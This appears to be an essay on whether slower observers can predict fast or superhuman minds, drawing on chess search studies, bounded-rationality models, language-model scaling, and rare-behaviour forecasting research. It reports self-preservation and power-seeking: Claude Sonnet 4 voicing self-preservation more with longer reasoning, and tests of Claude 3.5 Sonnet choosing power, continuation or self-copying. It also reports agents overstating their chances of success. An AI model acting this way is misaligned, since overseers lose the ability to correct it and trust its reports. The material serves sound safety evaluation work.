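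A satisficer, which takes the first option that is good enough, can be easier to predict than a mind that looks for the best one. Suppose a satisficer goes through 1,000 possible railway timetables in an order that an observer knows, and stops at the first one with average delays under three minutes. If ten of the 1,000 are that good, she has to check about 90 on average to find its choice. If it wanted the best timetable, she would have to check all 1,000. Running the satisficer 1,000 times faster makes it choose sooner but doesn't change its choice. But it might use the extra time to raise its standards, and then she has more to check.

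In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. Its path winds because it goes around pebbles and climbs steep slopes at an angle. Someone who saw only a sketch of the path might think a skier or a boat had made it. Simon argues that the path is complicated because the beach is, and that another small creature with the same home would take a similar route. He suggests that the same is true of people. Someone who adapts well does what her surroundings and goals require, so her behaviour reveals how her mind works only where she fails to adapt. The ant, for example, can't see far ahead and is easily trapped into a long detour, and an observer can learn from the detour about the ant as well as the beach.

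If Simon is right, a forecaster who knows a fast mind's goal and surroundings can ignore most of what happens inside it. But she may need to know more about the surroundings than she would for a slower mind. An ant that could see the whole beach would avoid the detour, and its first steps might depend on a ridge 50 metres away. An observer with a map of only the first metre would predict the short-sighted ant better.

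Simon also counts a person's memories as part of the environment. This makes his claim easier to accept but less useful for prediction, because a forecaster can't inspect someone's memories the way they can inspect a beach, and a fast mind adds new memories quickly.

### What a million-fold speed-up buys

A faster mind can look further ahead, but often not by much. If there are *b* options at each step, looking *n* steps ahead means considering *bⁿ* sequences. A mind that becomes *r* times faster can therefore look ahead by an extra

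log *r* / log *b*

steps in the same clock time, if it checks every sequence.

| Options at each step | Extra steps at 1,000 times the speed | Extra steps at 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 35 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. If a player who checks every sequence four moves deep, counting both sides' moves, thought a million times faster, he could search only about eight moves deep in the same time.

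Some writers conclude from such arithmetic that being much more intelligent than a person would bring little benefit. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that looking further ahead gets exponentially harder, but replies that people may be nowhere near the limit. He cites superforecasters, the volunteers who did best in a large forecasting tournament. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, presumably without thinking three times as fast.

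Sotala also points out that experts don't usually consider more options than novices, because they recognise the situation and know which few are worth thinking about. In chess this can help as much as an enormous speed-up. Checking all 35 moves in each position to a depth of four means looking at about 1.5 million sequences. With the same effort, a player who can tell which six moves deserve attention in each position can look about eight moves deep. A player who checks every move would have to think 1.5 million times faster to get that far. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to expect modest gains in foresight from weak superhumanity, but it is little guide to the gains from strong superhumanity.

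The same arithmetic also makes the forecaster's job harder. If a fast player sees four moves further than she does, she needs a million times as long to check what he saw. His limits help her predict his choice only if those four extra moves don't usually change it.

### Choosing with errors

The standard model of a bounded agent is the noisy-choice formula from inverse planning, which works for any set of options:

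P(*a*) ∝ exp(*βU*(*a*)),

where *U*(*a*) is how good option *a* is for the agent and *β* again measures its reliability. The agent makes fewer mistakes when they would cost more.

Suppose a mind is choosing between two railway timetables, one worth 1.0 to it and the other 0.8. The probability that it picks the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2*β*)), which is 55% when *β* is 1, 88% when *β* is 10 and more than 99.99% when *β* is 50. If extra thinking time raises *β*, an observer who knows which timetable is better can predict a fast mind's choice more confidently than a slow one's.

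But suppose she is only 60% sure which timetable is better. Her probability that the mind makes the choice she expects is then 0.6 times the chance that it picks the better timetable, plus 0.4 times the chance that it picks the worse one.

| *β* | Chance that the mind picks the better option | Forecast by an observer who is 60% sure which is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% |
| 10 | 88% | 58% |
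| 50 | Over 99.99% | 60% |

Her forecast never goes above 60%, however large *β* gets. A more rational mind makes fewer errors, but that doesn't help her judge which timetable is better. By the time *β* is 10, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from her not knowing this, and she can reduce it only by learning more about timetables.

The formula also has a weakness, which Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. It accounts for how good an option is but not how hard it is to find. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but to the blue star when finding that route takes a longer search. The route itself is no harder to travel in the second case, so the formula gives the same probabilities in both. A mind with more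 time to think would find the route to the orange star, but it might still miss one that requires an even longer search. Greater speed is therefore unlikely to reduce all of a mind's errors equally, the way raising *β* does.

### Estimating how far a mind looks ahead

Jacob and colleagues instead estimate how much thinking an agent does before it acts, which they call its inference budget. They assume that the agent runs a search it could stop at any point and still have an answer, as a chess player can stop and play the best move found so far. The forecaster finds which stopping points would have produced the agent's past choices and uses them to predict the next one. Testing every budget up to 20 steps takes no more searching than testing 20 alone, because a 20-step search has already passed through the first 19.

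The first test of the method used five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes. The method predicted their next moves correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice formula, which also couldn't distinguish the agents that looked far ahead from those that didn't. However, this was close to an ideal case, because the agents used the kind of search that the method assumed.

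With real chess players, the gain was much smaller. The method predicted 44.17% of moves. The best earlier approach, which varied how much the search relied on a player's first impressions rather than how long it ran, predicted 43.77%, and a network that imitated people without searching predicted 42.06%. In a third test, where people described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three, estimating budgets made no clear difference to accuracy.

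The budgets themselves were more informative. In chess, the estimated budget was larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. A forecaster could perhaps extend this pattern to guess the budget of an unobserved mind with 1,000 times as long to think. But she would have to run a search that long to predict its move, so her prediction would come too late unless her computer was at least as fast as that mind.

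Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, used a similar idea to work out what an agent wants. Their simulated agents plan until they have considered a limited number of possibilities, carry out the partial plan, then plan again. In one test, an agent goes through a maze of locked doors to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. Because the agent doesn't look far ahead, it may have to go back for a second key, or it may waste its first key and never reach the gem.

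The observer is a program that keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. It extends a guess only when the agent has gone further than that guess covers, and drops guesses that don't fit the agent's actions. After three quarters of the agent's path, the gem the program rated most likely was the right one 74% of the time. A standard method got 33%, the same as chance, because it has to work out a good policy for every goal in advance and the problem was too large for that. With 20 possible attacks on a computer network, the program scored 87% and the standard method 5%. But in a taxi problem small enough to work out in advance, the standard method scored 92% and the program 67%.

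The program assumed that agents judge distances without considering the walls of the maze, but it could also infer the goals of agents that planned differently. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on agents that used the real distances, its accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. It was 53% with agents that gave up planning much sooner, and 79% with five human players. So the goals of better planners can be easier to infer, at least in mazes where the observer can also work out the good routes. The program also had a list of at most 20 possible goals, which an observer of an unfamiliar mind might not have.

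A mind's limits may also have little to do with how long it thinks. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with limited memory, which the paper says earlier work of this kind had mostly neglected. Running a mind faster doesn't improve its memory. If an em forgets the details of a contract after a month, at 1,000 times human speed it will forget them in about 43 minutes of clock time. A forecaster who knows this can expect mistakes about the contract after that, and more thinking won't prevent them, though rereading the contract could.

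### Guessing what others will guess

In some games, the hard part is working out how far other people will think. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, reported an influential experiment on one of these. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, and such players average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player expects 33 from everyone else and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. The guess at level *k* is

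50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*,

which gets closer and closer to 0. If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by changing their number. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people most often play at level 1 or 2, while expert game theorists get close to 0.

A player who reasons deeply can still be easy to predict here. At level 10, the guess is already below 1, so a mind that reasons to level 10 million picks almost the same number as one that stops at 10. An observer who can't follow the extra steps can still predict the guess to within one point.

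This model assumes each player expects the others to be exactly one level below. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) compares it with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives a general formula that covers both. The player works out what number each lower level will pick, averages these numbers weighted by how common she thinks each level is, and takes two thirds of the result.

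A fast mind playing against ordinary people would therefore be unwise to pick 0. If it thinks half of them will pick 33 and half 22, the average is about 28 and its best guess is 18.5. If it thinks they are picking at random, its best guess is 33, the same as a level-1 player's, however long it has thought about the game. To predict its number, an observer needs to know what it believes about the other players, but not how deeply it can reason. If it has read the published experiments, the observer can read them too and make a fair guess at its beliefs.

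With only two players, the forecaster doesn't need to know even that. Two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so a player who picks 0 can't lose, and a fast mind's choice is very predictable. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) explains that with more than two players no such safe choice exists, and the best number depends on what a player expects from the others. The forecaster then has to know what the fast mind expects the other players to pick.

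### Telling goals from mistakes

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse small ones. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) describes how economists account for this by adding a term for fairness to what the player wants. Another explanation is that the player wants only money and refuses by mistake, perhaps out of anger. Both explanations fit the refusals, but they lead to different forecasts for an em with 17 hours to consider an offer in one clock minute. The em will probably still refuse if it cares about fairness, but it will probably accept if people refuse only because they are hasty.

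Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which is what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what it wants into a policy π, meaning what it does in each situation:

*p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) produces that policy from that reward function. For example, the same behavior could come from a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, or from an agent that wants nothing and behaves that way regardless. It could also come from an agent that wants the opposite of what we think and always chooses the worst way to get it.

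Armstrong and Mindermann show that such explanations, which we would normally reject as contrived, are among the simplest. Given a description of the behaviour, a computer needs only a few more lines of code to produce any of them. A sensible account of human mistakes needs far more detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. And if we reverse both the goals and the planner in a sensible account, the result is about as simple as the original. So preferring simple explanations doesn't lead to the right one.

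This result is less of an obstacle to prediction than it might seem, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation, so all the explanations lead to the same, correct forecasts. Prediction is harder when she knows only some of the behaviour and uses an explanation to predict the rest. Suppose a chess teacher often loses to his pupil. He may be trying to win but playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose and hiding it. If he starts thinking 1,000 times faster, he should win more often in the first case but not in the second.

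Modest assumptions can help decide between such explanations. If we assume that the teacher notices an obvious checkmate, we can wait until he has one and see whether he plays it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. The two researchers hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. The programs for mazes and gems rely on similar assumptions about how the agents search. These assumptions are plausible for an em, whose mind works like a person's, but less safe for a mind that thinks in new ways, which might overlook a checkmate that is obvious to us.

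Looking inside the mind could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want him to win and have guessed from his confidence that his cards are better. If Alice were a program, someone who understood what its variables stood for could see which calculation it had made.

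Even if we know an agent's goal and assume that it makes no mistakes, its past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows that 60% of its usual patients do well on the first and 40% on the second. It then has to treat people who are also taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI might believe that 80% of these people would do well on the first treatment and 20% on the second, or that the figures are 40% and 80%. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, but they lead to opposite choices.

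Such an observer can sometimes still rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if she can prove that there is at least one option it won't take, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. In the medical example she can't rule out either treatment. She would have a better chance if more of the usual patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, because she could then infer more from the AI's experience about what it expects. Knowing that the AI thinks faster wouldn't help her, because it already chooses perfectly by its own beliefs, and she doesn't know what those beliefs are.

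## How much does more thinking change a decision, and can a slower observer foresee it?

When a chess player searches further ahead than an observer can, he is harder to predict only if the extra search changes his move. If he usually keeps his first choice, the observer can predict him by working out what he would choose after a short think. Nobody has a mind 1,000 times faster than a person's to test, but anyone can give an existing program 1,000 times as long to think. If no new information arrives in the meantime, the program makes the same decision that a copy running 1,000 times faster would have made in the original time. Experiments that vary thinking time therefore also test the effect of speed, but not of quality, since the program thinks in the same way throughout.

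### Searching one move deeper

Chess programs search in rounds. They look one ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player), then two, then three, and after each round they have a favourite move. In 1997, Hyatt and Newborn let Hyatt's program Crafty search unusually deep to see how often a further round changed its favourite. Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, and both programs searched to 14 plies. He later published the counts for 343 positions from real games on three web pages, *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*. Added together, they give these rates:

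| Depth of the new round | Crafty changed its move | DarkThought changed its move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| 4 plies | 30.6% | 31.8% |
| 6 plies | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| 8 plies | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| 10 plies | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| 12 plies | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| 14 plies | 15.5% | 13.7% |

Between 11 and 14 plies, both programs still changed their chosen move in about 16% of searches. Heinz found this surprising, and saw no conclusive sign that the rate would keep falling beyond 14 plies.

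Later experiments suggest that a chess program changes its choice of move less often as it searches deeper. Steenhuisen (2005) ran the program Crafty to 20 plies, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 positions from the opening phase. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions nearer the end of the game. The programmer Ed Schröder (2002) reported in *The law of diminishing returns* that from 16 plies on, his own program, Rebel, found a new best move less than 2% of the time.

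The figures of about 14% at 14 plies and below 2% at 16 come from different programs searching different positions. A drop that steep would be remarkable in one program. Guid and Bratko compared three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games and found that the benefit of further search shrinks at a rate that depends on the position and on how well the program judges positions. So there is probably no single rate at which more thinking changes a chess move, let alone a decision about something else.

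The table also shows that a copy of Crafty that stopped at 13 plies would have predicted the 14-ply copy's choice in 84.5% of positions. That is a good record for predicting moves, but the 13-ply copy would still be likely to lose a match. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that a program searching one ply deeper than its twin scores roughly 80% of the points. If the twins disagree on 16% of moves, they disagree about six times in a 40-move game, and those six moves account for a rating gap of about 240 Elo points.

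### A thousand times as long

How much deeper a faster program can search depends on how much longer each extra ply takes. Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* gives the example of ProDeo, a program for which one more ply roughly doubles the search time. At that rate, a program 1,000 times faster could search about ten plies deeper. With the same speedup, a player who checked every legal move could search only two plies deeper.

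As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of thinking time changes a mind's choice with probability 15%, and that it never goes back to an earlier choice. After ten doublings, which is 1,024 times as much thought, the chance that the choice is still the original one is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%.

Now suppose that the probability of a change shrinks by a fifth each time, so that it is 15% for the first doubling, 12% for the second and 9.6% for the third. The chance of agreement after ten doublings is then

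(1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.12)(1 − 0.096)… ≈ 50%.

The difference grows with more thought. After 20 doublings, or about a million times as much thought, agreement is 4% if the probability of a change stays the same and 46% if it shrinks. In the shrinking case, agreement never falls below about 45%, however fast the mind becomes. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the probability shrinks, and she can't learn much about that from the first few doublings. Steenhuisen's exponential decline suggests that chess is closer to the shrinking case.

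The illustration is too pessimistic because it assumes that changes are never reversed, which is false for chess. Heinz recorded whether each new favourite was "fresh", meaning that the program had not preferred it in any earlier round. At depths 11 to 14, about 40% of the changes were fresh and 60% went back to an old favourite. *Experimental Results* explains that a program that returns to the move it preferred two or three rounds ago typically has several good moves with nearly equal scores, which alternate in first place.

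Changes may also cluster in a few difficult positions. A 16% rate could mean that every choice has a 16% chance of changing in each round, or that one position in six is a toss-up that changes every time while the other five are already settled. In the second case, a slow copy would be right about at least five positions in six however long the fast one thought. The averages fit both, and the truth is presumably somewhere in between.

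If an observer's slow copy of the fast mind has preferred the same move since the third round, she can be fairly confident that the fast mind will play it. If the copy keeps alternating between two moves, she should divide most of her probability between them. She may not need to know which one it will be, because two moves with nearly equal scores should lead to about equally good results. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) notes that the values a program gives to moves have mostly stabilised by a depth of about 20 plies. The order of two moves can still change after that, but usually not because deeper search reveals that one is disastrous.

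The observer has a bigger problem when Crafty switches to a move it had never preferred before. This happened at 14 plies in 21 of the 343 positions, or 6%, and the observer could not have predicted the new move from Crafty's earlier favourites.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Language models think for longer by writing more tokens before they answer. This makes them more accurate on many problems, such as competition mathematics, but soon stops helping on others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that the gains from further reasoning level off, and that on questions that depend on factual knowledge, more reasoning can even reduce accuracy. This seems natural, since a person who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can't work it out by thinking longer. Even when accuracy stays flat, the answers may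 still be changing. If a model corrects ten answers and gets ten others wrong that it previously had right, its score stays the same, but a forecaster who expected the old answers is wrong about all 20.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think for longer. In one, a model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then reads up to five irrelevant statements, such as probabilities or snippets of Python code, and must calculate how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with irrelevant code.

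The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. They start with the distracting details, consider the simple answer, and then return to the details. They also try to use everything in the question, which is sensible in most problems but a mistake here. A slower observer who would have answered "two" herself would predict the short-thinking model almost perfectly but the long-thinking one less well, even though "two" is the correct answer.

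OpenAI's o3 failed differently. It stayed fairly stable with the irrelevant mathematics, and did better on the Python version when the researchers told it to think for longer. But it did worse when the question resembled a famous paradox, apparently because it took the familiar wording as a sign of a difficult problem, and it improved when more distractors made the paradox harder to recognise. When models had to predict students' grades, they started with a sensible guess, but with more reasoning they relied on plausible but irrelevant features of the students' lives. Showing them a few solved examples largely corrected this.

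Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out failures, so the results don't show that thinking usually hurts. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with long reasoning. The failures may also depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for answering questions about sound recordings. Its performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, its accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens. So a forecaster can't assume that a weakness measured in one model will appear in its successor.

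More worryingly, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a wish for self-preservation more often when it reasoned for longer. Testing the model with short reasoning could therefore mislead people about how it answers when it has longer to think.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An observer can learn to expect a mistake that a mind makes every time. She can't do the same with a mistake that comes and goes, even if she knows how often the mind is wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is of each sort, using a standard formula from statistics:

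error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose three planners each write timetables that should have an average delay of 3 minutes, and we measure error as the average squared difference from 3. The first planner's timetables always give 5 minutes, so its error is 4, all of it bias. The second's give 1 minute or 5 minutes equally often. Its error is also 4, but all of it is variance because its average is right. The third's alternate between 4 and 6 minutes, which gives a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, for an error of 5.

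For multiple-choice questions, a model gives a probability to each option, so the researchers used a version of the formula for probabilities:

E[CE(*y*, *f*)] = D(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[D(*f̄* ‖ *f*)].

Here *y* is the correct answer and *f* is the set of probabilities from one run of the model. *f̄* is a kind of average over many runs, and E means the average over those runs. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term on the right corresponds to bias², and the second is the variance. Other versions of the formula gave similar results.

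The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always fails in the same way and 1 for a model whose errors average out to zero. The planner that alternates between 4 and 6 minutes has an error-incoherence of 1/5.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, usually running each model at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. On every task, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one example, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every run.

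Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs for each science question at the median reasoning length, and the runs for each software task at the median number of actions. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

We can't quite infer from this what a faster copy would do. A model may think unusually long about a question because that particular run has gone wrong, so giving every run more time wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. Telling the model to use a larger reasoning budget is a closer test of speed. Hägele and colleagues did this too, and error-incoherence went down slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that larger budgets help models go back and correct mistakes, although the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

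Averaging several attempts reduces variance more reliably than thinking longer does. The researchers took many answers from o4-mini to the same science questions and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. As the theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, while the bias did not change. A fast mind that used its throughput to make 32 parallel attempts and averaged them would therefore be more consistent than one that made a single attempt. But this works only where the mind can combine the attempts before it acts, as it could when drafting a train timetable but not when sending a train to a platform.

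Whether better models are more consistent depends on how hard the question is. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As they made the networks larger, bias shrank faster than variance. Larger networks seemed to learn where to go before they learned to take a long series of steps without drifting.

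Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent and to serve no stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents.

### Is inconsistency the same as incoherence?

This conclusion drew a lot of criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper shifts between this definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. A commenter on the post argues that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a mind reasons incoherently.

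This objection to the word is right, because inconsistent behavior can serve a stable goal. A chess program that chooses at random between two equally good openings is inconsistent, but it plays to win just as much as a program that always uses the same one. The measure excludes this case because it counts only differences that affect the error. But it would count the varying results of a thief who tries a different window each night and sometimes fails to get in, even though his goal stays the same.

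A ratio also doesn't show how large the errors are. Suppose one mind gets 20% of its decisions wrong, always in the same way, and another gets 1% wrong at random. The second has much higher error-incoherence, but an observer who always forecasts the correct decision will be right about it 99% of the time. She'll be right about the first mind only 80% of the time until she learns its habit, after which she can be right every time. So a forecaster needs to know the sizes of the systematic and random parts of the error, not just their ratio.

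One critic asked whether he should feel reassured by a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, since nearly all its error would count as incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this does seem a much better position. He also defended the paper's general approach, saying he trusts simple definitions and measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

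That preference is reasonable, but only if the measurements capture the right thing. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the results can't support conclusions about the models, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would predict the same results. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation and its importance, but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a forecaster could do better by identifying the kind of failure than by relying on one number.

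Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they think training rewarded roughly the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect a more capable model to pursue it more accurately, so that bias would come to account for most of its error. Their results are therefore much weaker evidence about whether a model has the goal people intended than about how it falls short of the goal it has.

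### Asking the mind how it will do

An observer who can't follow a fast mind's reasoning could ask the mind for a forecast. The mind knows more about its own abilities than she does, and it can answer quickly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested such forecasts by asking AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) for the probability of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident throughout. Some predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time.

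An observer who records how often an agent succeeds can correct this kind of error. If the agent always gives itself a 77% chance of success but succeeds 22% of the time, its Brier score is 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. If she uses 22% instead, the score falls to 0.17. This correction works only while new tasks resemble the old ones. It also doesn't help her predict which tasks the agent will complete, because the agent gave the same estimate for all of them.

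Kaddour and colleagues also found that the agents' forecasts separated successes from failures better before they started than in a standard review after they had finished, even though they had strictly more information by then. Perhaps an agent that has just produced a solution tends to find it convincing. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. An observer may therefore get a better forecast by asking a fast mind what could go wrong than by asking whether it will succeed.

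### Rare acts at high volume

Even a forecaster who is right about almost every decision can be badly wrong about what a fast mind will do in a week. If each decision has a probability *p* of producing some rare act, and the decisions are independent, the probability that the act happens at least once in *n* decisions is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

An act with a one-in-a-million chance per decision has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million decisions. In ten million decisions, it is almost certain to happen at least once, and will happen about ten times on average.

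Someone who makes 20 noteworthy choices a day needs 137 years to make a million. An em running at 1,000 times human speed makes a million in 50 days, and 1,000 such ems together make a million in 72 minutes. Only the overall rate of decisions matters here, whether it comes from speed or from copies. An employer can safely ignore a bad decision that an employee has a one-in-a-million chance of making at each choice, but someone who puts those 1,000 ems in charge of a railway has to expect one about every 72 minutes on average.

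Copies do make a difference if their decisions aren't independent. If all 1,000 copies start from the same state and receive the same message, they may all do the same strange thing at once. The chance of something strange happening in a given hour is then lower than the formula gives, but the effects are much worse when it happens.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such acts. If a mind makes *N* decisions without doing the thing we fear, we can be 95% confident only that the chance per decision is below about 3/*N*. After 1,000 decisions without the act, the chance could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 occurrences in a million decisions. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million, we would need about three million decisions without the act.

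### Forecasting an act nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A model that refuses a dangerous request usually still had some chance of complying. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability, and it differs between requests. They estimate it by running the same request many times or, with less computation, by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful reply. In a normal test, the model would refuse both a request with a one-in-1,000 chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance, although only the first is a concern.

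Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the method predicts how high those will get as the number of requests grows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each request in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher when *p* is higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are, such as one request in 100 or one in 1,000. If the method's assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line.
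4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. It would be about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. The test would probably have produced no harmful replies, but its results can still be used to forecast the risk from the worst request in a set 100 times larger.

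The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes, such as the highest flood in a century. The theory applies to many kinds of data but not all, so Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against larger samples.

In one set of tests, the researchers forecast how likely models were to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including smaller tests, the figure was 72%. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was less accurate. It also underestimated the danger, which is the worse mistake in a safety test, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

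They also forecast misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power, keep it running or copy its own data elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option under any set of instructions were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The average error was larger, at 0.14, in the cases that matter most, where the test had found no instructions that made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. The researchers admit that answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it is free to act.

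An estimate that is ten times too high or too low is still useful. Someone deciding whether to let a fast mind make a million decisions needs to know whether to expect a disaster about once a day or about once a century, and the estimate is usually accurate enough for that.

The method has limits that matter more for a fast mind than for the models in the study. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them further would have been too expensive. They think the trend could continue to billions of requests, but nobody has tested this. They also assume that requests in real use come from the same source as those in the test. An adversary who adapts to the model would break this assumption, as would a mind that behaves differently when it notices a test.

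The test would also become invalid if the mind learned. The language models in the study kept the same weights throughout, so the 90,000th request reached the same mind as the first. An em that keeps running would change, and the test would go out of date like any other record of its behaviour. Restarting the em from a saved copy for each task would prevent this, but the test would still be valid only if each task gave it about as long to think as the test did. The same mind can give different answers when it has longer to think, as Sonnet 4's remarks about self-preservation suggest.

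## Do stable goals make a fast mind predictable?

A record of a mind's behaviour goes out of date as the mind changes or has more time to think. Knowledge of its goal might stay useful for longer. A passenger who knows that his driver wants to go to the airport can predict where they will end up without a record of the driver's past turns, and a driver who thought 1,000 times faster would presumably want to go to the same place. But goals help with prediction only if an observer can find out what a fast mind wants and the mind keeps wanting it.

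### Three ways to learn what a mind wants

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can infer almost nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence, by which he means its skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on one island. He allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

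Bostrom describes three ways to predict a fast mind. One is to start from its designers' intentions. An observer can predict that the mind will pursue the goal they choose, even before they have built it, but only if they know how to make it pursue that goal stably.

An observer can also try to predict a brain emulation from the motives of the person it was copied from. The emulation might keep those motives, perhaps even after enhancements that make it superintelligent. But Bostrom warns that the copying, or any later enhancement, could easily corrupt them.

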